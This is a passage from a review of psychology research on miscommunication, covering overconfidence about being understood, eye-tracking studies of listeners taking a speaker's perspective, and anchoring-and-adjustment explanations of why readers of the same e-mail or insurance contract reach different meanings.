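In 61 per cent of exchanges, the speaker and listener both thought the meaning had got across. They were both wrong in nearly half of those, or about 29 per cent of all exchanges. Feeling unsure would not have been a reliable warning either, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.23 for speakers and 0.17 for listeners who shared the speakers' language.

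Lau and colleagues describe a field study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information that the departing doctor considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well.

### Listeners who think they have understood

The recipients in Kruger and colleagues' second experiment and the listeners in Lau and colleagues' study overestimated how well they understood the messages, and by more than the senders and speakers overestimated how clear they were. An egocentric anchor in the usual sense can't explain this, because listeners never had the private knowledge that supposedly misleads speakers. Lau and colleagues point out that egocentrism is therefore unlikely to fully explain the speakers' overestimates either. If general overconfidence inflates listeners' estimates, it probably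 inflates speakers' estimates too.

Once a listener has chosen her own interpretation, the other three may no longer seem like real possibilities. Ren and colleagues suggest something similar. She would be starting from her own interpretation and failing to move away from it, but this fits the anchoring account only loosely, because she has no reason yet to think she is wrong.

Statisticians would also expect some overestimation on any hard task. When people are right only 42 per cent of the time, they have more room to overestimate their performance than to underestimate it. But Ren and colleagues found that this could not explain the effect of language. Italians did better with Spanish than with Northern Jiangsu Chinese, yet they overestimated themselves by 40 points with Spanish and 28 with Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Mandarin speakers were about equally accurate with both languages, but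 they overestimated themselves by 53 points with Northern Jiangsu Chinese and 45 with Spanish.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to the confidence people get from recognising some of the words. However, all their listeners first saw each sentence translated into their own language, so they always knew what the words meant. The familiar sound of a related language may have been enough to produce the effect. Confidence accounted for the effect in their statistical analysis, but this adds little support for their explanation, because rating one's confidence in an answer is almost the same task as saying whether the answer is right.

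Both studies were preregistered, and both again found that people overestimate how well others understand them, even in a shared language. But they tested speech, and neither varied what the speaker privately heard or saw. The voicing and joke experiments provide the best evidence about the cause of writers' overconfidence, and the original results are still the only ones for those experiments.

### How far the results support adjustment

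Most of these experiments measure the gap between a prediction and the truth. The anchoring-and-adjustment account predicts such a gap, but so does any theory in which people rely too much on their own perspective. The gap could appear whether a writer starts out certain that she will be understood and then lowers her estimate, combines her own view with the reader's in one step, or never considers the reader and is just unsure how well she writes.

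The last possibility is the easiest to reject, because people evidently take some account of who is listening. Savitsky and colleagues' speakers gave different predictions for friends and strangers, and Lau and colleagues' speakers gave different ones for Chinese and American listeners. The e-mail studies offer less evidence about whether people make this adjustment in steps than the experiments with Tom's messages, in which Epley and colleagues limited students' time and compared their predictions with ranges of plausible answers.

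Researchers could apply the same methods to people's own e-mails. Each writer would predict how many of 100 readers would detect her sarcasm, then give the lowest and highest numbers she found plausible. If writers start high and stop adjusting at the first plausible number, a writer who says 80 might have accepted anything from 50 to 80. If her range were instead 70 to 90, her error would come from her beliefs about readers, and adjusting further within that range would not correct it. Researchers could also hurry some writers to see whether they become even more confident, as they should if they start near 100 per cent.

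### What reduces the overconfidence

Keysar and Henly told their speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, but the speakers still overestimated how well they were understood. So did the speakers in Lau and colleagues' study, who saw all four meanings before each phrase, which made the ambiguity hard to miss. Neither study included speakers who were unaware of the ambiguity, so we can't tell whether knowing about it helped a little. Keysar thought that people would do worse in daily life, where nobody points out that a sentence has two meanings.

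No one has properly tested whether paying people for accuracy makes them better at judging how clearly they communicate. Lau and colleagues rewarded speakers for getting their meaning across and listeners for identifying it, but not for judging their success accurately. A study could offer a prize for the most accurate prediction, as Epley and colleagues did for estimates about cola, to test whether people can correct themselves when they have a reason to.

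Reading a message aloud in the wrong tone reduced overconfidence in Kruger and colleagues' fourth experiment, and a writer can do this alone. In their second experiment, switching from e-mail to voice reduced the gap between senders' predictions and recipients' accuracy from 22 points to 5. Recipients became more accurate, while senders stayed as confident as before. Emoticons might work in the same way. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes research in which Thompson and Filik concluded that emoticons may mark sarcasm more efficiently than extra words do. But a writer who thinks her sarcasm is obvious has no reason to pick up the phone or add a winking face.

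Keysar (2008), in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, writes that his group tried giving listeners feedback and stressing that their private information was irrelevant. Both reduced the influence of the listeners' own perspective on how they understood instructions, but neither removed it. Learning the listener's actual interpretation helped Damen and colleagues' participants with later messages, but writers seldom get that feedback.

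In conversation, a speaker usually gets only a sign that the listener is satisfied, and Keysar and Henly's listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who phoned a travel agent to book a ticket. When she asked for his first initial, he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He cleared that up and spelled his surname, but she heard the last two letters, O and K, as "OK". She said OK in reply and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

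## Following instructions from someone who cannot see everything

A listener may know things that the speaker doesn't, and has only a second or two to allow for this before acting on what the speaker says. To study this, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, sat two people on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots. One of them, the director, told the other which objects to move. Some slots had closed backs, so the listener could see a few objects that the director couldn't.

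In one grid, the listener saw three candles of different sizes. The smallest was in a closed slot, so the director could see only the two larger ones. When he told her to move the small candle, he must have meant the medium one. But from her side, "the small candle" best described the hidden one. If she starts from her own view, the hidden candle is her egocentric anchor, and she has to correct her interpretation before she picks up the medium one.

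The director was a research assistant following a script. Each of the 20 listeners worked through 12 such grids while a small camera on a headband recorded where they looked. In half of the grids, the researchers replaced the hidden candle with something that didn't fit the instruction, such as a toy monkey. In a second experiment, 40 new listeners put the hidden objects into the closed slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew that the director didn't know about those objects.

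| Object in the closed slot | Looks at it per trial | Time spent looking at it | Trials in which listeners reached for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fits the instruction | 1.01 | 420 ms | 23% |
| Experiment 1, doesn't fit | 0.65 | 178 ms | none |
| Experiment 2, fits the instruction | 0.90 | 452 ms | 20% |
| Experiment 2, doesn't fit | 0.33 | 106 ms | one trial |

Most of the listeners who reached for the hidden object went on to pick it up. Listeners picked it up in 17 per cent of the relevant trials in the first experiment and 15 per cent in the second. Barr's *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking* describes a later version in which the hidden object was inside a bag, so the listener couldn't see it either. The error rate was again about 20 per cent.

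### What the eyes add to the answer

Listeners never reached for the wrong object in about four-fifths of the trials, but recording only their choices would miss the difficulty they had in understanding the director. In the first experiment, they looked at the hidden candle an average of 584 milliseconds before they looked at the correct one. They also took longer to settle on the correct candle when the hidden object was a candle than when it was a monkey, with a median delay of 0.7 seconds in both experiments.

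Epley and colleagues found that students were slower to predict that a listener would disagree with them about sarcasm, but response times alone can't show what a person considered before answering. People need only about 200 milliseconds to plan an eye movement, so their eyes follow the director's words closely and show which objects they considered first.

The eye movements are much better evidence that listeners start from their own perspective than that they stop adjusting at the first plausible answer. A person estimating the freezing point of vodka can move gradually away from zero, but a listener choosing between two candles has no intermediate options, so one who picks up the hidden candle hasn't adjusted at all. Someone who stops at the first plausible interpretation should also never choose that candle, because the director couldn't plausibly have meant one he had never seen.

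The hidden candle also fit the word "small" better than the correct one did, which may have made listeners look more egocentric than they usually are. Barr describes an experiment in which the two objects fit equally well. Even then, 65 per cent of listeners asked at least once which object the director meant, although he could see only one of them. This result did not hold for Asian participants.

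### Children and adults

In 2004, Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar used a task of this kind to compare children with adults. Both groups looked equally quickly at the hidden object that fitted the instruction, but the adults were faster to correct themselves and look at the one the director meant. The researchers concluded that children and adults start from the same egocentric anchor, and that adults make fewer mistakes because they are better at moving away from it.

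That result fits anchoring and adjustment well, but equally quick looks show only that the two groups are alike. Both could have been considering the director's view to some extent from the start. Nadig and Sedivy (2002), in *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution*, found that five- and six-year-olds were sensitive to what their partner could see while they were still interpreting the instruction. Nadig and Sedivy took this as evidence against an initial egocentric stage.

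Results from a different visual task partly support the idea of a shared anchor. In *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults*, Surtees and Apperly tested 136 people, from six-year-olds to adults. All age groups found it harder to judge what another person saw when it differed from what they saw themselves, and this interference did not shrink with age. But the other person's view also interfered when participants judged what they themselves saw, which is surprising if people consider the other view only afterwards, as a correction.

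It is also unclear what improves as children get older. Zhao, Wang and Apperly (2017) found that children aged 8 and 10 made more egocentric errors when they had more to remember about the speaker's perspective. Yet they found no clear evidence that these memory demands explained why the older children did better.

### Using the speaker's view from the start

By comparing a hidden candle with a hidden monkey, Keysar and colleagues showed that listeners consider objects the director can't see, but not that they start by ignoring his view. Testing that would require comparing the hidden candle with the same candle in an open slot. If listeners start entirely from their own view, they should at first look at the candle equally often in either slot. If they use the director's view immediately, as one cue among several, they should look at the hidden candle less often from the outset, though still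 more often than at the monkey. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged that their results fitted both possibilities.

Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, made the missing comparison between shapes both people knew about and a shape only the listener knew about. A director told the listener to put a coloured shape above the red triangle when there were two identical red triangles. If the director knew about both, the listener was equally likely to look at either. If only the listener knew about one of them, she looked more at the one they both knew about from the earliest moments. She still looked more at the triangle only she knew about than at an unrelated shape.

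Later researchers expressed this idea as a weighted average of the two views, like the formula for predictions about Tom's messages. From the listener's view, each red triangle has a 50 per cent chance of being the right one, while from the director's view, the shared one is certain to be right. If the listener puts a weight of 0.4 on her own view, she gives the private triangle a 20 per cent chance and the shared one 80 per cent as soon as she hears the words. If she started from her own view and adjusted later, she would begin at 50 per cent for each.

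An instruction that fits two identical triangles sounds odd, however, and may prompt listeners to think about what the director knows. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, avoided this by using instructions with only one possible meaning, such as "pick up the big duck". The display held a big and a small duck, and a big and a small box. People usually say "big" to distinguish an object from a smaller one of the same kind, so a listener who hears "big" can't yet tell whether "duck" or "box" will follow. But if the small box is in a closed slot, the speaker sees only one box and has no reason to call it big. A listener who uses the speaker's view can therefore look at the big duck before hearing "duck".

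The 16 listeners favoured the duck earlier when the small box was hidden than when both people could see everything (*p* < 0.01), and the difference began 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of "big". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people always begin with their own view and correct it later.

### A head start for shared objects

Barr, who had worked on the original candle experiments, accepts that listeners don't begin by ignoring the speaker's view. But he argues that most evidence for the weighted average confuses where listeners look before an instruction with how they process its words. Listeners know which objects the speaker can see long before the speaker names one, so they may already be looking at those objects when the word comes. Even in the second candle experiment, listeners looked more at shared objects than at hidden ones in the five seconds before the critical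 instruction. This head start could last into the instruction without affecting how listeners process the words.

To separate the two, Barr asked listeners to click on a bucket in a display that also contained either a buckle or a stepladder. "Buckle" and "bucket" begin with the same sounds, so people who hear "buck" tend to look at the buckle more than they would at the stepladder. The extra looks measure how strongly the sound brings the buckle to mind. Either both the speaker and the listener could see the buckle or stepladder, or only the listener could.

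In the first 200 milliseconds, before the word could have affected their eyes, listeners looked at this object about 20 per cent of the time if it was shared and 5 per cent if it was private. Suppose these figures reflect how likely they thought it was that the speaker would name it, and that they divided the remaining probability equally among the other three objects. On hearing "buck", an ideal listener would rule out everything but the buckle and the bucket. Her probability for the buckle would then be

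0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.27), or about 43 per cent, if it was shared, and

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.32), or about 14 per cent, if it was private.

The stepladder's probability would be zero either way, so the sound should have much less effect when the buckle is private. Barr found hardly any reduction, and two further experiments gave the same pattern. By contrast, when listeners heard "empty the bucket", the verb did reduce the pull of the buckle, presumably because a buckle can't be emptied.

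In Barr's account, hearing the words themselves brings in a listener's own view, even when she was expecting the speaker to name something else, and any correction comes later. He also read values off the published graphs of the triangle experiment and found that the private and shared triangles had similar effects until about 600 milliseconds after the word began. This supports the idea of a late correction, but not the claim that people start entirely from their own view.

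Critics point out that Barr's listeners heard recordings, and that people may keep better track of a live partner's knowledge. Barr replies that his listeners clearly did keep track, since they looked much more at shared objects before the word. Critics who blame the recordings would have to explain why this knowledge guided listeners' expectations but not their response to the sound. Critics also question statistical corrections for where people are already looking. Barr's main comparison doesn't need such a correction, because listeners are equally likely to be looking at a private buckle or a private stepladder before they hear the word.

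His argument is weaker against the experiment with the duck. Heller and colleagues found no difference between the conditions before the word "big" could have had an effect. However, they had excluded trials in which listeners were already looking at the duck, and Barr thinks such exclusions can bias the results. The two findings may also be compatible. Knowing that the speaker sees only one box could help a listener work out why he said "big", while the sound "buck" could still make her think of a buckle.

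### Taking the other person's seat

People might also take another person's view directly, without starting from their own. In *When Far Becomes Near*, Cavallo, Ansuini and colleagues (2016) asked 27 right-handed people whether an apple on a table was to the left or the right. They answered either from their own viewpoint or from that of a computer-generated man facing them across the table. From their own viewpoint, they answered faster when the apple was on their right or close to them.

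If people work out the man's view by reversing their own, an apple near them should still have an advantage. If they mentally move to his seat, an apple near him should have the advantage instead. The table shows the mean response times for the 25 people in the final analysis.

| Position of the apple, from the participant's side | Answering for themselves | Answering for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 628 ms | 817 ms |
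| Left | 725 ms | 756 ms |
| Near | 650 ms | 804 ms |
| Far | 702 ms | 778 ms |

Both advantages reversed, as expected if people remap the table to the man's position. The same happened in a second experiment when an empty chair replaced him. Answering for the man still took 115 milliseconds longer overall, but imagining oneself in his seat could also take time.

The reversal of left and right is weaker evidence than it looks. An apple on the participant's left is on the man's right, so the faster answer was "right" in both cases, and people may say that word more quickly. The speed of saying a word can't explain the difference between near and far, but people told to answer for the man may have looked toward his end of the table first. A third experiment helps to answer both objections. Cavallo and colleagues pushed the table against a wall and put bookcases on either side, which left no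 room for anyone to sit opposite. Participants still had to say the same words and judge the same positions, but the reversal disappeared.

But mentally rotating a table is different from ignoring some of the objects on it. A listener who imagined sitting in the director's chair would still have to remember that the director couldn't see the smallest candle. People may remap left and right but correct for hidden objects in some other way. The review *It's Not You, It's Me*, by Samuel, Cole and Eacott, interprets the varied results on visual perspective taking as a sign that people use several strategies.

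### Thinking about the director or following a rule

A listener could also succeed at the grid task by ignoring everything in a closed slot, without thinking about the director. Her mistakes might then be lapses of attention rather than egocentric errors. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, note that adults make the same errors when the instructions give them such a rule and mention no other viewpoint.

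Studies comparing the two kinds of instruction have had conflicting results. In 2010, Apperly and colleagues found that people made more errors when they had to consider what a director could see than when they followed an equivalent rule. That suggests using another person's view is difficult beyond the demands it places on attention. But in another study from the same year, people were equally accurate either way and faster when they considered the director. In a different task, Samuel and colleagues asked people to judge how a disc's colour would look through a blue filter. When participants had to work out the filtered colour without seeing it, their knowledge of the disc's true colour biased their answers. The bias disappeared when they imagined how the disc looked to another person.

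An experiment by Savitsky and colleagues partly answers the attention objection. Participants looked at and reached for hidden objects more often when a friend gave the directions than when a stranger did. A rule about closed slots would be the same whoever was speaking, so the listeners' ideas about their partner evidently mattered. They might also have concentrated less in general with a friend.

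### When each person sees something different

In most of these tasks, the listener sees everything the speaker sees, plus something extra. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) instead gave the two people conflicting views, with no closed slots to ignore. The speaker looked at a screen, silently prepared a description and turned away. One of the objects then changed into another. The listener saw the change but heard a description the speaker had planned for the old display.

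Suppose the speaker saw a large and a small bone, a large envelope and a raincloud, and prepared to say "the large bone". The raincloud then turned into a small envelope. From the listener's view, "large" could now be the start of "the large bone" or "the large envelope", but the speaker had seen only one pair that differed in size. The researchers varied how many such pairs each person saw, which let them separate the two views completely. The table gives the predictions and the average time listeners took to choose the object.

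| Size pairs the speaker saw | Size pairs the listener saw | If listeners start from their own view | If they weight both views | Observed, Experiment 1 | Observed, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Fast | Fastest | 1,074 ms | 963 ms |
| One | Two | Slow | In between | 1,234 ms | 1,075 ms |
| Two | One | Fast | In between | 1,222 ms | 1,088 ms |
| Two | Two | Slow | Slowest | 1,109 ms | 1,034 ms |

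Neither account predicted the results. Listeners were fastest when both people had seen one pair, slower when both had seen two, and slowest when the numbers differed. Their eye movements followed a similar pattern. In the second experiment, listeners favoured the correct object before hearing its name only when both people's views allowed it.

Each experiment had 32 listeners. In the first, the speaker missed a change only when the numbers of pairs differed, so those trials also put more strain on the listener's memory. The second experiment removed this problem by having the speaker miss a change every time. Listeners were still about 48 milliseconds slower when the numbers differed than when both people had seen two pairs (*p* = 0.037). They chose correctly 98 per cent of the time on trials where the change made the description misleading, so they had not forgotten what the speaker knew.

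Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners who notice a conflict may stop guessing ahead and wait for the noun, or may lose time switching between the two views because they can't use both at once. Switching would be closer to adjustment than to a weighted average, because listeners would consider one view after the other. But the results don't show which view they consider first.

It may be easier to remember that someone doesn't know about an object than to reason from a mistaken belief about it. Barr and colleagues attribute this idea to Westra and Nagel, who ask in *Mindreading in Conversation* how listeners can respond so early to a speaker's knowledge if reasoning about other minds is slow. The idea would explain why listeners used the speaker's view quickly when a box was hidden but not when an envelope had replaced a raincloud. Another, earlier experiment by Hanna and colleagues counts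 against it. An experimenter gave the speaker a wrong description of an object, and listeners quickly interpreted the instructions from the speaker's mistaken view. But they may have paid attention to what the speaker believed because they heard the experimenter make such an obvious mistake.

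## Why readers of the same text reach different meanings

In most of the experiments on communication, one person tried to work out what another saw, meant or would understand. But two people may read the same e-mail or contract without thinking about each other and still reach different meanings. Anchoring and adjustment could explain this, because readers who start from different interpretations and adjust too little will still differ at the end, even with the same evidence.

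The anchoring-and-adjustment explanation only applies to readers who doubt their first reading. Readers who see nothing wrong with their first reading have no reason to adjust it, so when two of them disagree, it is because their first impressions differed.

### How far apart two readers should end up

Suppose a manager sends Anna and Ben the same e-mail: "Let's talk about your draft on Monday." Anna's last draft went badly and Ben's went well. On a scale from 0 (a friendly invitation) to 100 (a reprimand), Anna's first impression is 90 and Ben's is 10. Both suspect that recent experience has influenced their impressions, and both know the manager well enough that they would reach 50 if they kept thinking. These numbers are invented.

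Call their anchors *a*₁ and *a*₂, the reading that their knowledge supports *x*, and the relative adjustment β, as in the bus experiments. If both have the same β, the difference between their final readings is

[*a*₁ + β(*x* − *a*₁)] − [*a*₂ + β(*x* − *a*₂)] = (1 − β)(*a*₁ − *a*₂).

The value of *x* cancels out, so the disagreement depends only on how far apart they started and how far they adjusted. With a β of 0.5, Anna ends at 70 and Ben at 30, which leaves them 40 points apart, half their original difference.

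The result is different if readers stop adjusting at the first plausible answer they reach. Suppose Anna and Ben both find anything from 40 to 60 plausible. Anna comes down from 90 and stops at 60, while Ben goes up from 10 and stops at 40. They end 20 points apart, which is the width of the range, and would end just as far apart if they had started at 100 and 0. If they both start above 60 or both start below 40, they stop at the same number. A reader whose first impression already falls within the range doesn't adjust it at all.

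| Anna's anchor | Ben's anchor | Final gap if both cover half the distance | Final gap if both stop at the first plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 | 55 | 17.5 | 5 |

Under the stopping rule, readers with opposite first impressions disagree more when the text allows more readings. Simmons and colleagues note that most people find a wide range of values plausible. In Epley and colleagues' fifth experiment, the two informed groups ended about 17 points apart when their plausible ranges were about 14 points wide. But ambiguous texts should divide readers more under almost any theory, so the distance between the anchors is again the clearer test.

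An experiment with numbers gives some idea of what happens when anchors are more distant. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019), 236 students answered 24 general-knowledge questions, then answered them again after considering anchors 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent above or below their first answers. The table, calculated from the published averages for each question, shows how far they moved toward the anchor as a percentage of the first answer.

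| Distance of the anchor from the first answer | Average move toward a lower anchor | Average move toward a higher anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 40% | 16.9% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 33.6% |

The students moved further as the anchor became more distant, up to a distance of 60 per cent, roughly as they would if they always adjusted by the same share. Beyond 60 per cent, the size of their moves hardly increased, which fits the stopping rule better. But the stopping rule doesn't fit the nearest anchors. A student who finds an anchor plausible has no reason to adjust away from it, so when the anchor was 20 per cent away, the average move from the first answer should have been close to 20 per cent. It was about half that or less. The averages may combine two kinds of response, since the students moved toward the anchor on only 55 per cent of the answers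 and may have kept their first answer on most of the others. Teovanović also used different questions at each distance, with only three for each combination of distance and direction, so differences between the questions could partly explain the levelling off.

### Judging what a character feels

In *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, Yik and colleagues used a task closer to ordinary reading. In their first study, 183 students in Hong Kong read 20 short scenarios that could be read as pleasant or unpleasant. In one, James and his wife ate quietly in a restaurant. Beforehand, each student learned either that the couple regard silence as a sign of intimacy or that they regard conversation as one. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how well words such as "content" and "at ease" described the character's feelings.

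About half of the students gave their judgement, while the others had to judge as if they had never read the background. A second study, with 152 students, added neutral background as a baseline.

| Study and instruction | Favourable background | Neutral background | Unfavourable background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, judge normally | 3.11 | not used | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| Study 1, disregard the background | 2.84 | not used | 2.38 | 0.46 |
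| Study 2, judge normally | 3.13 | 2.63 | 1.99 | 1.14 |
| Study 2, disregard the background | 2.79 | 2.59 | 2.38 | 0.41 |

The large gaps between students who judged normally are not errors, because a couple who enjoy silence probably are happier at a quiet dinner. The smaller gaps are harder to justify, because students who had fully set the background aside would have given the same ratings whichever version they had read. These gaps were 60 per cent smaller than the normal ones in the first study and 64 per cent smaller in the second, but they were still large, at 0.93 and 0.81 standard deviations.

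This result is good evidence that background can push readers of the same sentence apart and that they can't fully undo its influence. Yik and colleagues randomly assigned backgrounds to scenarios, so the students' prior knowledge can't explain the result. The result is much weaker evidence of adjustment. A student who has just read that James likes silence may picture a contented couple, and the picture may stay with her when she tries to judge the scene afresh. That would be closer to selective accessibility. She might also give the background too much weight, as with Tom's messages.

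The second study provides slight evidence about where people stop adjusting. Students who judged normally were 0.50 points above the neutral rating after favourable background and 0.64 below it after unfavourable background. Those who disregarded the background were 0.20 above and 0.21 below. These last two distances would be similar if people stopped at opposite edges of a shared range, but also if they moved 60 per cent of the way to neutral after favourable background and 67 per cent after unfavourable background.

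In the third study, Yik and colleagues tested the adjustment more directly with time pressure, but they replaced the background with numbers. They showed 205 students "sample answers" that were either all 1 or all 9 on a nine-point scale. Some students had 25 seconds to give four ratings, and the rest had no time limit. After the researchers excluded 13 students who ran out of time, the hurried students' ratings averaged 4.63 after the high anchor and 3.93 after the low one, a gap of 0.70 points. The unhurried students' ratings averaged 4.26 and 4.07, a gap of 0.19 points (*p* = 0.04 for the difference between the gaps).

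Most of that difference came from the high anchor. Time pressure raised ratings there, but the result is doubtful because its *p*-value of 0.04 was above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set for these comparisons. After the low anchor, time pressure made no significant difference (*p* = 0.41). The hurried students finished in 14 seconds on average and the unhurried ones took only 18, so the limit probably worked by making people rush.

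The sample answers also influenced readers far less than the background did. The sample answers were 8 points apart, and even the hurried students' ratings differed by only 9 per cent of that distance. A more informative test would hurry students while they try to disregard what they know about James. If they adjust step by step, hurrying them should widen the gap left by the background.

### Disagreeing about pollution and finches

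Contracts show what can happen when readers don't realise they disagree. Under American law, a court normally enforces clear wording as written, but if an insurance policy is ambiguous, the court should read it in the policyholder's favour. A judge therefore has to decide whether other reasonable people could read the words differently.

In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested how well people can predict whether others will read a text the way they do. They asked 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park, and 64 judges at a conference, to decide one of two insurance claims. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and each person had to decide whether "pollution" had caused the illness. In the other, an explosion at a building site shook a nearby house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had damaged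 it. Everyone then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. For the judges, the table shows how much agreement they expected from other judges.

| Readers and term | Said yes | Agreement they expected | Said no | Agreement they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | 45% | 61% | 42% | 63% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, pollution | 12% | 70% | 61% | 69% |
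| Judges, earth movement | 23% | 71% | 71% | 73% |

The rest could not decide. Laypeople overestimated agreement by an average of 19 points for pollution and 24 for earth movement, while judges overestimated it by 26 and 15. The judges disagreed less than the laypeople, but those in the minority did not realize it. Only four of 33 judges thought pollution had caused the illness, and they expected most of their colleagues to agree.

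A much larger study found the same tendency. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,380 people and tested 25 insurance terms. One claim involved a policy that covers damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph" and a house hit by waves that strong winds drove from a lake. On claims the researchers expected to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement by 15 points on average.

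People also differ over what ordinary words mean. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half compared animals and half compared American politicians. Each person answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not choosing at random. A statistical model that grouped people who answered alike found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The estimated chance that two people shared a version ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

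Marti and colleagues also report that two people picked at random agreed on half of the judgements on average, with a range of 33 to 62 per cent across the concepts. These figures can't be simple rates of matching answers, because when a large group chooses between two options, at least about half of all possible pairs must match, even if the group splits evenly. A more useful finding is that participants expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, and this estimate hardly changed whether the true figure was near zero or near 80 per cent.

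Someone who gives that figure whatever the question has apparently settled on it, rather than consistently adjusting too little from the belief that everyone thinks alike. If she starts at 100 per cent and always comes down to 67, she covers 66 per cent of the distance to the correct answer when half of the others agree with her, but 165 per cent when 80 per cent agree.

Two-thirds may even be a sensible figure. Suppose a reader has no idea how many people would answer yes, and considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. She then notices that she would answer yes herself, which gives her a sample of one. The standard formula for updating such a belief puts the expected share of people who agree with her at

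(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3.

If the true shares were spread evenly, this estimate would be right on average. It would be too high for questions that divide people and too low for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Solan and colleagues chose terms on which courts had disagreed, so they would have found overestimates even among people who reasoned this way. Waldon and colleagues found that people sometimes slightly underestimated agreement when it was high, as this explanation predicts.

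The contract and concept studies therefore show that readers reach different meanings and often don't realise it, but not that anchoring and adjustment is the cause. None of the researchers varied where readers started, limited their time or asked them which readings they found plausible.

### Other reasons for disagreement

Anna and Ben would disagree even after unlimited thought if their knowledge supported different readings. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are those readings, the gap between them becomes

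(1 − β)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + β(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

As two readers adjust further, their anchors contribute less to their disagreement and their beliefs contribute more. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 90, but Anna's knowledge supports 60 and Ben's supports 40. They end up 10 points apart if they adjust halfway (β = 0.5) and 20 points apart if they adjust all the way (β = 1). Extra time or a reward for careful reading should therefore reduce disagreement that comes from people's anchors, but may increase disagreement that comes from what they know. Nobody appears to have tested this on the contract questions.

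Readers' knowledge affects what they take words to mean, as well as what they believe about the writer. *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate without sharing concepts, describes the view that people with different expertise have different knowledge of words. A geologist and a homeowner might well disagree about what "earth movement" means, even if neither stopped thinking too soon.

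People who know the same facts can also apply a word differently. Solan and colleagues recount an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay on the word "lie". All 67 participants said that a man who had eaten a cake and denied it was lying. In another story, a man calls in sick because he plans to go to a championship game, then finds that his slight stomach ache is food poisoning. 57 per cent said he had lied, 31 per cent said he hadn't, and the rest couldn't decide. For some people, a lie apparently has to be false, while others care more about the intention to deceive, and adjusting further from their first answers wouldn't settle that difference.

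Marti and colleagues' findings fit this explanation because people answered so consistently. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether words such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, and the model again found several versions of each concept. But consistency doesn't rule out anchoring, because a person who thinks first of a whale's size each time can start from it and give the same answer twice. Participants may also have disagreed about the describing words. Most agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful, perhaps because they had different ideas of grace.

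Readers may also prefer the meaning that suits them. Blackman (2011), in *Smoking Article on Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, discusses research on how policy preferences affect the reading of legal texts, prompted by patterns in judges' decisions that are hard to explain otherwise. Solan and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with laypeople. For some, "pollution" or "earth movement" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for others it meant that the insurer did not. Across both claims, 25 of 60 people said the term applied when that meant the insurer had to pay, and 26 of 60 said so when it meant the insurer did not.

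That result rules out a strong general bias for or against insurers, but a comparison of this size would miss a difference of less than about 18 percentage points more often than not. The participants also had nothing to gain from either answer, unlike a homeowner with a cracked wall. Waldon and colleagues did find a lean toward the policyholder. When the researchers thought a claim was clearly covered, 89 per cent of people agreed with them, but when they thought it clearly wasn't, only 72 per cent did. However, "yes" always favoured the policyholder in their study, so people may have preferred to say yes.

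Motivated reading could also work through anchoring and adjustment. A homeowner may think first of the meaning that gets her wall repaired, or she may examine an unwelcome meaning more critically and keep adjusting until she reaches one she prefers. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to record her first reading before telling her which one would get the wall repaired.

### Different anchors or different amounts of adjustment

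So far Anna and Ben have adjusted by the same share. Suppose instead that both start at 90 and their knowledge supports 50, but Anna covers 40 per cent of the distance and Ben covers 70. She ends at 74 and he ends at 62. They disagree by 12 points, but both think the e-mail is more of a reprimand than an invitation. Readers with the same anchor and knowledge can't end on opposite sides of 50 unless one of them overshoots. Differences in adjustment could explain why one reader is more suspicious than another, but not why one takes a message as hostile and the other as friendly.

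If some people habitually adjust less than others, they should stay closer to the anchor on one question after another. Teovanović found some sign of this. The students' scores for how far they moved toward the anchors had a reliability of 0.71, which is usually considered acceptable. But the average correlation between any two questions was only 0.11. Combining many questions can produce a fairly reliable total even when each one measures very little, because

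reliability of the total = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. With 24 questions and a correlation of 0.11, this gives about 0.75. With six questions it gives only 0.43.

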